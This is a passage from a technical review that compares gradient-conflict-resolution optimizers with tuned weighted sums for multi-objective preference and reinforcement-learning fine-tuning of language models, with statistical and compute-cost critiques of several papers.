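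RACO's outer front therefore means that its models separated the agreed pairs more strongly. No method, including RACO, can get around the contradictory labels on this measure.

A higher learning rate, a smaller $\beta$ or a longer run could also raise $a$. The measure includes neither $\beta$ nor the reference model, so these changes would tend to widen the gap in probability on agreed pairs and push the whole front outwards. Chen and colleagues used the default DPO configuration of TRL, a library for training language models, unless they specified otherwise, and they report no search over learning rates. That configuration may suit RACO's updates better than those of the weighted sum.

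The gradients at the start of training point the same way. Let $A$ be the average gradient on the agreed pairs and $C$ the average gradient on the contradictory pairs under the quality label. The conciseness label only reverses the sign of $C$, so a weighted sum with weight $w$ on quality has the gradient

$$0.4A+0.6(2w-1)C.$$

With $w=0.8$ this is $0.4A+0.36C$, and with $w=0.7$ it is $0.4A+0.24C$. Any other combination of the two objectives' gradients with positive coefficients changes only the share of $C$ and the total length. RACO's correction usually shifts some influence to the objective with the smaller weight, which reduces the share of $C$. RACO with a weight of 0.8 may therefore start out like a weighted sum with a weight closer to 0.5 and a different learning rate. The match becomes less exact later in training, once the two gradients on a contradictory pair differ in length.

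Chen and colleagues prefer this measure for their ablations because it is more deterministic than a judge's scores. But it tests only how well the model ranks existing summaries, and a model can rank them well without writing better ones.

### Fronts based on generated text

The results for quality and faithfulness avoid that problem because the judges scored new summaries. RACO again had the better front on both models. Its advantage was largest at weights such as 0.2 and 0.8, where Chen and colleagues say it beat the ends of the other methods' fronts on both objectives.

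On BeaverTails, RACO's reported trade-off was better than the baselines' on all four models. On Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma3-4B-Instruct, RACO was the only method that consistently improved one objective without sacrificing the other. At high harmlessness weights, however, it scored slightly lower than the baselines on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness, so neither RACO nor the baselines were better on both objectives.

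The paper compares fronts for eight combinations of model and objectives, and RACO does better in all of them. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, but a default learning rate that suits RACO better could, because it would put the weighted sum at a disadvantage in every experiment.

### Win rates on safety prompts

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's responses with those of AMoPO and the weighted sum at three weights. For each model and weight, the table gives the lower and higher of RACO's two win rates.

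| Model | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | Helpfulness weight 0.5 | Helpfulness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.9%, 78.9% | 50.6%, 59.0% | 53.0%, 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.4%, 57.8% | 49.4%, 64.5% | 53.6%, 54.2% |
| Gemma3-4B-Instruct | 45.8%, 47.6% | 47.0%, 48.8% | 54.8%, 63.9% |

RACO did best on Gemma3-4B-Base, where its win rates at weights of 0.5 and 0.8 were between 59.0% and 76.5%. But six of its 24 win rates were below 50%. On Gemma3-4B-Instruct, RACO lost to both baselines, including the plain weighted sum, at weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

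These win rates have wide margins of error. Chen and colleagues do not give the number of comparisons, but the percentages are all very close to multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each is based on between 83 and 166 comparisons. A win rate near 50% would then have a 95% margin of error of 8 to 11 points. None of RACO's six losses is clear by that standard, and RACO clearly beat both baselines in only two to four of the twelve combinations of model and weight.

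The comparison is further complicated because the judge, GPT-5.1, was instructed to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, whatever weights the model was trained for. A method can therefore win at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 by favouring harmlessness more than the user asked, or lose at 0.2 by favouring helpfulness more than the user asked. CAGrad's correction pulls towards the neglected objective, so some of RACO's wins and losses may come from its position on the Pareto front. The results for Gemma3-4B-Instruct fit this explanation, but those for Qwen3-4B-Instruct do not, since RACO did best there at a helpfulness weight of 0.2.

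The sample responses show the same difficulty. In one example at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, a user plans to break someone's bicycle brakes. The response from the model trained with AMoPO praises the plan, the weighted-sum model's response advises against it but seems to miss the intent, and RACO's rejects it outright. In another example at the same weight, a user asks for slang terms for adult films. Both baselines list some, while RACO's model declines. Chen and colleagues count both of RACO's responses as successes, but a developer who set helpfulness to 0.8 might consider the second a failure to follow the weights.

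### The extra setting that RACO received

RACO's radius $c$ limits how far the update may depart from the weighted gradient. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the two base models. They do not report how many values they tried or which data they used to choose them.

The weighted sum is RACO with $c=0$, so tuning $c$ gives RACO one more hyperparameter than its baseline. Keeping the best of several values favours RACO even if $c has no real effect. Trying four values, for example, would take 20 RACO runs per model, against 5 for the weighted sum. With 15 more runs, the weighted sum could have been tuned over different learning rates or a finer grid of weights.

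In an ablation on Qwen summaries, Chen and colleagues compared $c=0.35$, 0.4 and 0.45 and concluded that performance is fairly insensitive to $c$ within this range. A larger $c$ slightly improved the quality score but made the summaries more verbose. The range is much narrower than the one they used across models. Results at 0.1 and 0.2 would have been more informative, because they would show whether the advantage grows steadily as the method moves away from the weighted sum.

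The clipping ablation compares RACO with ordinary CAGrad built around the user's weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, ordinary CAGrad put much of its correction on the objective the user cared less about. Clipping improved the held-out scores for both objectives. Across the five weights, it helped most at 0.2 and 0.8 and made little difference near 0.5, which is expected because the cap seldom takes effect when the weights are equal.

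This is good evidence that clipping improves CAGrad for DPO, but weaker evidence about whether conflict resolution helps, because clipping brings CAGrad's update closer to the weighted sum's and, as in the small DPO problem described earlier, lengthens the step. A longer step could raise both scores by teaching the model more about the agreed pairs, and a higher learning rate for the weighted sum might do the same.

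The experiments support the claim that RACO gives better fronts than a five-point sweep of the weighted sum at default training settings. They do not establish that its fronts are better than those of a fully tuned weighted sum. Showing this would require searching over the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each method, and repeating runs to measure how much each front varies.

Chen and colleagues released their code and the checkpoints they judged safe, so others can run these tests. One independent attempt is ai-sherpa's *RACO reproduction bundle*, written for a challenge in which participants used coding agents to reproduce conference papers (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026). Its script trains a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BeaverTails, using a weighted sum, CAGrad and RACO at five weights each. The suggested run has only 180 steps with a batch size of 4. It varies the method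 and the weights but not the learning rate, so it could check whether RACO's lead appears on a small scale, but not whether the lead survives tuning.

### MGDA-Decoupled against equal weights

Vári-Kakas and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Every response has a score from 1 to 5 for each of four objectives: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They formed all six pairs of responses to each prompt. For each objective, they kept the pairs in which the two responses had different scores on that objective.

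They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for one pass over 49,000 prompts and tested them on the other 15,000. GPT-4o compared each model's response with a "golden" response, the one in the dataset with the highest total score. The next table shows the overall net win rate, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Training | Gemma | Qwen |
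|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| One DPO loss on summed scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled scored highest on both models, beating equal weights by 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. On Qwen, equal weights alone gained 4.0 points over the starting model, compared with 4.7 for MGDA-Decoupled.

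The other rows give little support to the idea that the gains come from comparing gradients. MGDA-Normalised also compares gradients, but it scored below equal weights on Gemma and level with them on Qwen. GroupDRO uses only the loss values, and it came second on Gemma.

How the objectives are combined may matter more than whether gradient conflict is resolved. On Qwen, summing the four scores before forming pairs and training on a single DPO loss did 2.2 points worse than summing four DPO losses. That difference is about three times the gap between equal weights and MGDA-Decoupled.

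### How uncertain is the 1.2-point gap?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested whether each method was significantly better than the starting model, and on Gemma only MGDA-Decoupled was. They did not test whether MGDA-Decoupled was significantly better than equal weights. A significant result for one method but not for another does not show that the two methods differ significantly.

We can estimate the missing sampling error from the published percentages. Score each comparison as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. MGDA-Decoupled won 56.3% and lost 40.3%, so the variance of one score is

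$$0.563+0.403-0.160^2\approx0.94.$$

Over 15,000 prompts, the standard error of the net win rate is $\sqrt{0.94/15{,}000}$, or 0.79 percentage points. The result for equal weights has almost the same standard error. Both models answered the same prompts, so the standard error of the gap also depends on the correlation $r$ between their scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{gap}}\approx0.79\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

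| Correlation between scores | Standard error of the gap | 1.2 points in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.1 |

The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation were above about 0.7. The paper's own tests suggest that it is lower. In those tests, which compared the methods on the same prompts, GroupDRO's 1.5-point lead over the starting model was not significant, so the standard error of that lead must have been at least about 0.77 points.

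If the same holds for the comparison with equal weights, the 95% interval for the 1.2-point gap is at least as wide as −0.3 to 2.7. The correlation could be higher between two fine-tuned models than between a fine-tuned model and the starting model, which would narrow the interval somewhat. On Qwen, the 0.7-point gap would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.84.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Retraining each model with a different seed would add more, but the paper reports no repeated runs.

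### Does MGDA-Decoupled get closer to the Pareto front?

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. The eight differences in net win rate range from 0.3 to 1.4 points, and five are 0.4 or less. Each difference is about as uncertain as the overall gap.

All eight results favour MGDA-Decoupled, but they aren't independent, so chance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for eight independent results. For each model, the judge scored the same kind of response to the same prompts on four related criteria. If the four results for a model always rose and fell together, there would be only two independent results, and both would favour MGDA-Decoupled by chance a quarter of the time.

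The paper presents MGDA-Decoupled partly as a fairer method, which should protect the worst-performing objective. On Qwen, that objective is helpfulness, where the net win rate is −57.1 for MGDA-Decoupled and −57.4 for equal weights. MGDA-Normalised did slightly better than both, at −56.8.

Even a significant gap would not show that MGDA-Decoupled moves the front, because the weighted sum was tested with only one set of weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues defend equal weights as neutral, since the four datasets come from the same prompts and no objective ranks above the others. This is a good reason to value the objectives equally, but equal loss weights may not give the best results even for someone who does. Honesty and truthfulness overlap, for example, so equal weights may count much the same quality twice. GPT-4o's overall verdict may not weight the four objectives equally either.

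It is also unclear which learning rate Vári-Kakas and colleagues used. The main text gives $5\times10^{-7}$ and the appendix gives $1\times10^{-7}$. Even if every method used the same rate, a fivefold difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, and the paper reports no search that would show whether either value suits equal weights. The researchers did adjust $\beta$, setting it to 0.5 because lower values made training unstable, but they do not say whether this happened with every method.

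They expect larger gains where the objectives are more opposed, as with helpfulness and harmlessness, but the formula for MGDA-Decoupled suggests a limit. On a single pair with opposite labels, its update is proportional to the difference between the two losses and lowers whichever is higher. It therefore leaves a new model at 50% and pulls any other model back towards 50%. A developer who wants the model to favour the refusal would need a weighted sum, or a version of the method that accepts weights. Any larger gains would have to come from pairs on which the labels agree.

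### CAGrad-Clip as a component

Vu and colleagues adopted CAGrad-Clip for a different problem, deciding which preference labels are worth paying for. Their method, OGC-DPO, chooses both a pair of responses and the objective under which to label it. It favours labels predicted to change the model in ways that earlier labels for that objective have not.

OGC-DPO had a higher average reward than random selection and two earlier selection methods, ActiveDPO and APO, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The experiments covered three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets with two, four and five objectives. Each method received 1,800 labels over six rounds.

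Every model in this comparison was trained with CAGrad-Clip, at equal weights and $c=0.5$. This is the right design for comparing selection methods, but the gains are therefore not evidence for CAGrad-Clip. The reported standard deviations come from three evaluation seeds, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

In some of the results, resolving gradient conflict at each step with CAGrad-Clip did not stop some objectives from gaining at the expense of others over the whole run. With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the models trained on labels chosen by ActiveDPO and APO became more harmless but less helpful than the starting model. On HelpSteer, which has five objectives, the baselines mostly gained complexity and verbosity and lost helpfulness or correctness.

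The choice of labels had a large effect with the optimizer held fixed. On the same model and dataset, the average reward was 10.7 with OGC-DPO, 9.4 with random selection and 8.6 with either ActiveDPO or APO. One possible reason is that ActiveDPO and APO collected labels for every objective on each pair they chose, while the other two could collect a label for just one. Opposite labels on the same pair largely cancel when the objectives are weighted equally, so ActiveDPO and APO may have used part of their labeling budget on labels that had little effect on the model.

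Leaving out the pairs on which the objectives disagreed lowered OGC-DPO's average reward in all nine combinations, although these pairs made up 50% to 60% of those OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF. Vu and colleagues conclude that such pairs can carry useful information. They could test whether CAGrad-Clip uses that information better than a weighted sum by setting $c$ to zero in the same code and tuning the learning rate again.

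## What do comparisons in reinforcement learning show?

Reinforcement learning comparisons suggest that balancing how strongly each reward affects the update often helps. They give much weaker evidence that resolving gradient conflict adds a further benefit. No published comparison described here tests a gradient conflict resolution method against a weighted sum with a full search over weights and learning rate.

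### Adding up rewards before computing the gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a reward function for each objective scores them. An advantage $A_i(x,y)$ measures how far a response's reward on objective $i$ is above what the model usually gets on that prompt. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely, using the gradient

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A_i(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

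Only $A_i$ differs between objectives, so a weighted sum of the gradients equals the gradient computed from the weighted advantage $\sum_i w_iA_i$. A weighted sum therefore needs only one backward pass, however many rewards there are.

The equality is exact for the first update on a batch of responses. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and similar algorithms then take further steps on the same batch and ignore changes in probability beyond a set range, which is called clipping. Clipping each objective separately can give a different result from clipping the combined advantage, but only for responses whose advantages have opposite signs.

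DPO losses share a formula, but rewards can have any scale. If harmlessness scores vary ten times as much as helpfulness scores, equal weights give harmlessness about ten times the influence. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation corrects this with almost no extra computation, so normalisation is a natural alternative to methods that compare gradients.

The shortcut works only if all the rewards score the same responses. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trains one model both to choose database columns and to write queries. The gradients from these two roles conflicted often throughout training, and the paper uses PCGrad to stabilise it. Normalising the rewards could balance the roles, but it could not merge their advantages response by response because the roles produce different outputs.

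### Normalising each reward

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt. It adds up the rewards for each response, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding them:

$$A^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(r_i-\bar r_i)}{\mathrm{sd}\big(\sum_i w_ir_i\big)},\qquad A^{\mathrm{GDPO}}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i-\bar r_i}{\mathrm{sd}(r_i)}.$$

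GDPO then rescales the result across the whole batch. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither reward. GRPO gives the better and worse responses advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, whether the better one earns one reward or both. GDPO gives 0.71 and −0.71 when the better response earns one reward, and 1.41 and −1.41 when it earns both.

GDPO is still a weighted sum, but its effective weight on each reward is $w_i/\mathrm{sd}(r_i)$, which changes from prompt to prompt. For example, if 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 of the 16 are short enough, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.24, so GDPO roughly doubles the weight of length relative to correctness on that prompt.

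Liu, Dong and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in formatting. Both methods used settings from an existing GRPO recipe, so if tuning favored either method, it was probably GRPO.

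Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation left the smaller model with no correctly formatted responses. Correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have had too little influence. A larger weight on format might have prevented this failure, but the experiment did not include one.

### A sweep over reward weights

Liu, Dong and colleagues also varied the weights in a mathematics experiment, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They fixed the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with both GRPO and GDPO. They report that GDPO had the better trade-off between accuracy and length across these settings.

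Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect with either method. At 0.25, clearly more responses to problems from AIME, a difficult math competition, exceeded the length limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness.

For GRPO, the formula suggests a second reason. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, or all are right, only the length reward varies within the group. Its weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

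$$\frac{w\,(r_{\mathrm{len}}-\bar r_{\mathrm{len}})}{w\,\mathrm{sd}(r_{\mathrm{len}})}=\frac{r_{\mathrm{len}}-\bar r_{\mathrm{len}}}{\mathrm{sd}(r_{\mathrm{len}})}.$$

A length weight of 0.25 therefore gives the same update on such a prompt as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weight after the division, so the weight does not cancel within the group.

Changing the length reward itself had a larger effect. In a second version, a response earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table shows results on AIME with both weights at 1.

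| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version beat the starting model on both measures. With the new reward, the length weight also had a more predictable effect, as the share of long responses rose steadily when the weight was lowered. These results show how much a weighted sum can gain from better rewards and normalisation, without separate gradients. However, the sweep compares only two kinds of weighted sum and doesn't include a gradient conflict resolution method.

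The best weights may also change during a run. *SAW* (2026) tracked the two tool-calling rewards under GRPO with equal weights and found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward kept changing. The paper proposes adjusting the weights by training stage.

### Does GAPO's gain come from normalisation?

Li and colleagues tested GAPO with PPO on Mistral-7B, using the PKU-SafeRLHF data and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They scored the results with the same two models. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a KL coefficient of 0.05, and they report no search over either.

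| Training | Helpful, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Harmless, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
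| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on every measure. Fast RL, which starts with equal weights on the rewards and adapts them during training, did about as well as MGDA on PKU-SafeRLHF and better on HH-RLHF. The table does not include a weighted sum with fixed weights.

The comparison with MGDA suggests that the gain comes from normalisation. With two objectives and $p=1$, GAPO does not use the angle between the gradients, so its advantage over MGDA cannot come from detecting conflict. The $p=2$ version, which follows PCGrad's direction when gradients conflict, had a lower average score than $p=1$ on PKU-SafeRLHF (7.24 against 7.70) and almost the same score on HH-RLHF (11.23 against 11.19). When GPT-4o judged the responses, $p=1$ did clearly better than $p=2$.

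It is not entirely clear which update Li and colleagues used. The main text applies GAPO's coefficients to the normalised gradients, but an equation in the appendix applies them to the original losses. Both coefficients are 0.5 when $p=1$, so implementing the appendix equation would give an ordinary equally weighted sum. The equation may only be shorthand, and the training code would show which update was used.

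Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO, the version that accepts user preferences, with a weighted sum of rewards, training each at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They judge P-GAPO's Pareto front to be better overall. But P-GAPO also ignores the angle between the gradients, so this result again supports normalisation rather than conflict resolution.

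The same weight can also have different effects in the two methods. If the harmlessness gradient is longer than the helpfulness gradient, a helpfulness weight of 0.4 in P-GAPO corresponds to a larger helpfulness weight in the weighted sum of rewards. A finer sweep of the weighted sum might therefore reach some of P-GAPO's points.

An ablation that separates the two explanations would need at least three objectives, because with two gradients of equal length all the methods follow the plain average. It could compare the plain average of the normalised gradients with MGDA applied to the same gradients. Any gap that remained after tuning each method's learning rate would come from MGDA's use of the angles between gradients.

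### Agreement matters more than conflict in ORPG

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two effects. Its method computes a gradient for each reward. When the gradients conflict, it applies PCGrad, or a one-sided version if one objective has priority. When they agree, it reduces the influence of the longer gradient without changing the length of the summed update.

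When gradients agree, the method mixes their ordinary sum with a reference direction in which the gap between their lengths is smaller. The reference gets more weight as the gradients agree more closely. Suppose the lengths are 4 and 1 and the cosine is 0.5. The ordinary sum gives the two directions influence in the ratio 4 to 1, and a reference that uses the square roots of the lengths gives 2 to 1. At full mixing strength, the cosine of 0.5 puts half the weight on the sum and half on the reference, giving a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.41 on the longer gradient would point the same way.

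Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for helpfulness and harmlessness, with three training runs per method. The scores are averages over three datasets.

| Training | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The standard deviations were at most 0.05, so variation between runs does not explain ORPG's lead. Fang and colleagues compared the components of their method and found that the rule for gradients that agree contributed more to the gain than the handling of conflicting gradients, though both helped.

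*GD²PO* (2026) argues that GDPO still fails when the advantages for different rewards point in opposite directions, because adding them hides the disagreement. Its method filters out conflicting advantages and reweights the prompts. In the comparison above, this made almost no difference to GDPO's scores.

ORPG's lead does not prove that separate gradients are necessary. ORPG also handles clipping and advantage scaling differently from GRPO and GDPO, clipping each objective separately and putting both rewards' advantages on a shared scale. The table lists only one setting for each baseline, so it is unclear whether other reward weights would have narrowed the gap.

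ORPG's results in mathematics partly reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and length. It had the highest average accuracy, 66.7%, but its responses on AIME averaged 4,613 tokens, compared with 2,255 to 2,541 for the three trained baselines. Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority when gradients conflicted, and rewarded brevity only among correct answers. They report that ORPG also had the largest hypervolume, calculated from accuracy and length at three token limits. A baseline with a smaller length weight, or with Liu, Dong and colleagues' reward for short correct answers, would be a fairer comparison.

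### PAMA: comparing advantages instead of gradients

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method meant to achieve MGDA's balance with less computation. PAMA minimises an upper bound on the length of MGDA's combined gradient instead of the length itself. The bound depends only on the advantages, so PAMA does not need a separate gradient for each objective.

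PAMA first sets every negative advantage to zero, then chooses the weighted average of the resulting advantages that is closest to zero. For a single response, this is the smallest advantage. A response that is better than usual by 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness gets 0.3. A response that is worse than usual on either objective gets zero, so PAMA reinforces only responses that are better than usual on every objective.

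PAMA can stop updating at a point that is not Pareto-critical, although He and Maghsudi conclude that training has reached a Pareto-critical point when the combined advantage is zero. In the earlier example, a full answer, a refusal and a partial answer are equally likely and have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Both rewards average 0.47, so every response is below average on at least one objective and PAMA would make no update. But moving probability from the partial answer to the other two in equal shares would raise both averages, and an equally weighted sum would make that change.

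The empirical results are also mixed. On the smallest model, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on both positive sentiment (2.32 against 1.62) and length (1.42 against 1.23), where longer responses scored higher. He and Maghsudi repeated this experiment with eight seeds. They used only one seed for the larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2:

| Training | Harmlessness reward | Length reward |
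|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

He and Maghsudi call this a favourable trade-off, but PAMA had the best harmlessness score and the worst length score. No method in the table dominates another, so the three models could all lie on the same Pareto front.

The baselines make the source of PAMA's gains hard to identify. In these experiments, MGDA-UB also takes its coefficients from advantages, so the results do not cover MGDA with full gradients. The baselines used standard PPO, while PAMA used the version that drops negative advantages. Training a weighted sum with that version would show how much of the gain on GPT-2 comes from dropping them.

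### Seven methods on three small models

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison. They trained three Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules gave each response a 0 or 1 on each objective, so these were not learned human preferences. Besides the weighted sum, MGDA, PAMA and Tchebycheff scalarization, they tested three methods that adapt the weights:

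- GradNorm adjusts the weights using gradient lengths and how fast each objective is improving.
- The Lagrangian method maximises accuracy and raises the weights on conciseness and clarity while they are below a target of 0.9.
- Dynamic weighting updates the weights using each objective's gradient.

None of the seven methods improved every objective on all three models. On the Qwen2.5 base model, GradNorm quickly lost accuracy as responses became shorter and clearer, while the Lagrangian method kept accuracy but did little for the other two objectives. On the instruction-tuned version, the weighted sum and dynamic weighting lost accuracy, and PAMA kept it without improving the rest. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, some methods improved all three objectives. Balancing gradient lengths is therefore not always enough, although it seems to have helped in GAPO.

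The result for dynamic weighting is less favourable than in the paper that introduced it, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025). That paper reports that dynamic weighting produced better fronts than PAMA and fixed weights under two training algorithms, and improved two of three objectives under a third. However, it summarises each front by averaging each objective over the front's points, so the score depends on where along the front those points lie.

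The adaptive weighted sum mentioned earlier is Lu and Jiang's own method, CTWA (covariance targeted weight adaptation). It raises an objective's weight when the covariance between that objective's reward and the training signal is too low. CTWA smooths the covariances over successive batches, and calculating them adds little compute to training.

On Qwen3, CTWA had the highest accuracy, with competitive conciseness and clarity. On the two Qwen2.5 models with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, CTWA was slightly less accurate than the Lagrangian method but more accurate than every other method, and it also did well on conciseness and clarity. With GRPO, CTWA was sometimes less accurate than the Lagrangian method, PAMA or Tchebycheff scalarization, but each of those had other weaknesses. For example, Tchebycheff scalarization collapsed under REINFORCE.

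Lu and Jiang also gave CTWA information that they did not give the weighted sum. They set CTWA's covariance target at 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other objectives, but kept the weighted sum's weights equal. During training on Qwen3, CTWA's weight on accuracy grew much faster than its weights on the other two objectives. A fixed sum with a larger weight on accuracy might have avoided some of the same losses, but Lu and Jiang did not test one.

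The covariance condition even guarantees that suitable weights exist at each step. Lu and Jiang do not make this argument, but it follows from their condition and the reasoning behind MGDA. Let $C$ be the matrix of covariances between the rewards, averaged over prompts, and choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined reward:

$$w=\arg\min_{w_i\ge0,\ \sum_i w_i=1} w^\top Cw.$$

The covariance of every reward with this combination is then at least $w^\top Cw$. Unless that minimum is zero, a small enough update in the space of policies improves all the objectives without comparing gradients. A real network may not be able to make that update exactly, and the weights may have to change during training. Starting a new run with the final weights from a CTWA run and keeping them fixed would show how much of CTWA's advantage depends on changing the weights.

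## What comparison would settle the question?

A fair test has to count all the compute each method uses, including the runs spent finding its settings. Most comparisons so far have covered only the finished models. One could still reasonably defend gradient conflict resolution on the grounds that it needs only one run, while a tuned weighted sum may need dozens to match it.

### One adaptive run or a search over weights?

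A grid of weights in steps of 0.1, with zero allowed, has $\binom{K+9}{K-1}$ points for $K$ objectives, or 11 for two, 66 for three and 286 for four. Trying six learning rates at each point would take 66 runs for two objectives and 1,716 for four. *AutoScale* makes the defenders' argument that even the more efficient weight searches take more compute than applying an existing adaptive optimizer, because they need several training runs.

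The adaptive run takes more computation than an ordinary one, though usually by a small factor. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass. If every preference pair has a label for all $K$ objectives, a step therefore takes about as much computation as $1+2K$ forward passes with separate gradients, and 3 with a weighted sum. The ratio is 1.7 for two objectives and 3 for four. Actual runs can be slower than this estimate. In the translation experiments of Xin and colleagues, MGDA took 2.4 times as long per step, although each task had its own examples. Royer and colleagues found that memory was the main bottleneck, and that reasonable batch sizes required either more processors or slower runs that accumulate gradients over several small batches.

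Trying six learning rates with a method that needs no loss weights would take about as much compute as 10 weighted-sum runs for two objectives and 18 for four. The defenders are clearly right that this is less compute than a full grid would take.

Their argument is weaker for methods that accept the user's weights. Chen and colleagues trained CAGrad-Clip at the same five weights as the weighted sum, so the method did not shorten that part of the search. It also adds a radius $c$ to tune. With five weights and six learning rates, the weighted sum takes 30 runs. Trying four values of $c$ as well brings CAGrad-Clip to 120 runs, which take as much compute as 200 weighted-sum runs at the ratio above.

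PCGrad and MGDA-Decoupled avoid the sweep, but they don't let the developer choose the trade-off. A developer who dislikes the result has to change the data, rescale the losses or switch methods. Avoiding the sweep therefore saves work only if the first trade-off these methods reach is one the developer wants.

### Cheaper ways to find weights

A full grid is also an inefficient way to search. Random search draws the loss weights, learning rate and $\beta$ together, so each run tests a new value of every setting. With 29 random configurations, the chance that at least one falls in the best tenth of the search space is $1-0.9^{29}\approx0.95$. This holds for any number of objectives, but with more objectives the best tenth may include settings that are far from the best one.

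The population-based training that Royer and colleagues used can try more configurations than it has models. With $N$ models and a fraction $Q$ replaced in each of $R$ rounds, it tries up to $N(1+QR)$ configurations. Twelve models, with a quarter replaced in each of ten rounds, would try up to 42. The method could work poorly in preference fine-tuning because it ranks models early in training, when results from a short DPO run may not yet be very informative, and by a single score, which may favour whichever objective improves fastest. Royer and colleagues mention a multi-objective variant that might be better suited.

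A developer could also train one model per objective and average their parameters, an approach that Vári-Kakas and colleagues list among related methods. If $\theta_i$ is the model trained on objective $i$, each mixture $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ is a new model that requires no further training. Four training runs would provide all 286 mixtures on the grid, though each mixture would still have to be evaluated. An averaged model may be worse than one trained directly on the weighted sum, but the developer could use the mixtures to find a promising region and then train models on a few weighted sums there.

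AutoScale is designed to find good fixed weights within a single training run. Copying the effective weights of an adaptive run, as Gama and Grassi did, takes two runs. A fair test should let the weighted sum use any of these searches, as long as their compute counts toward its total.

### Quality at each level of compute

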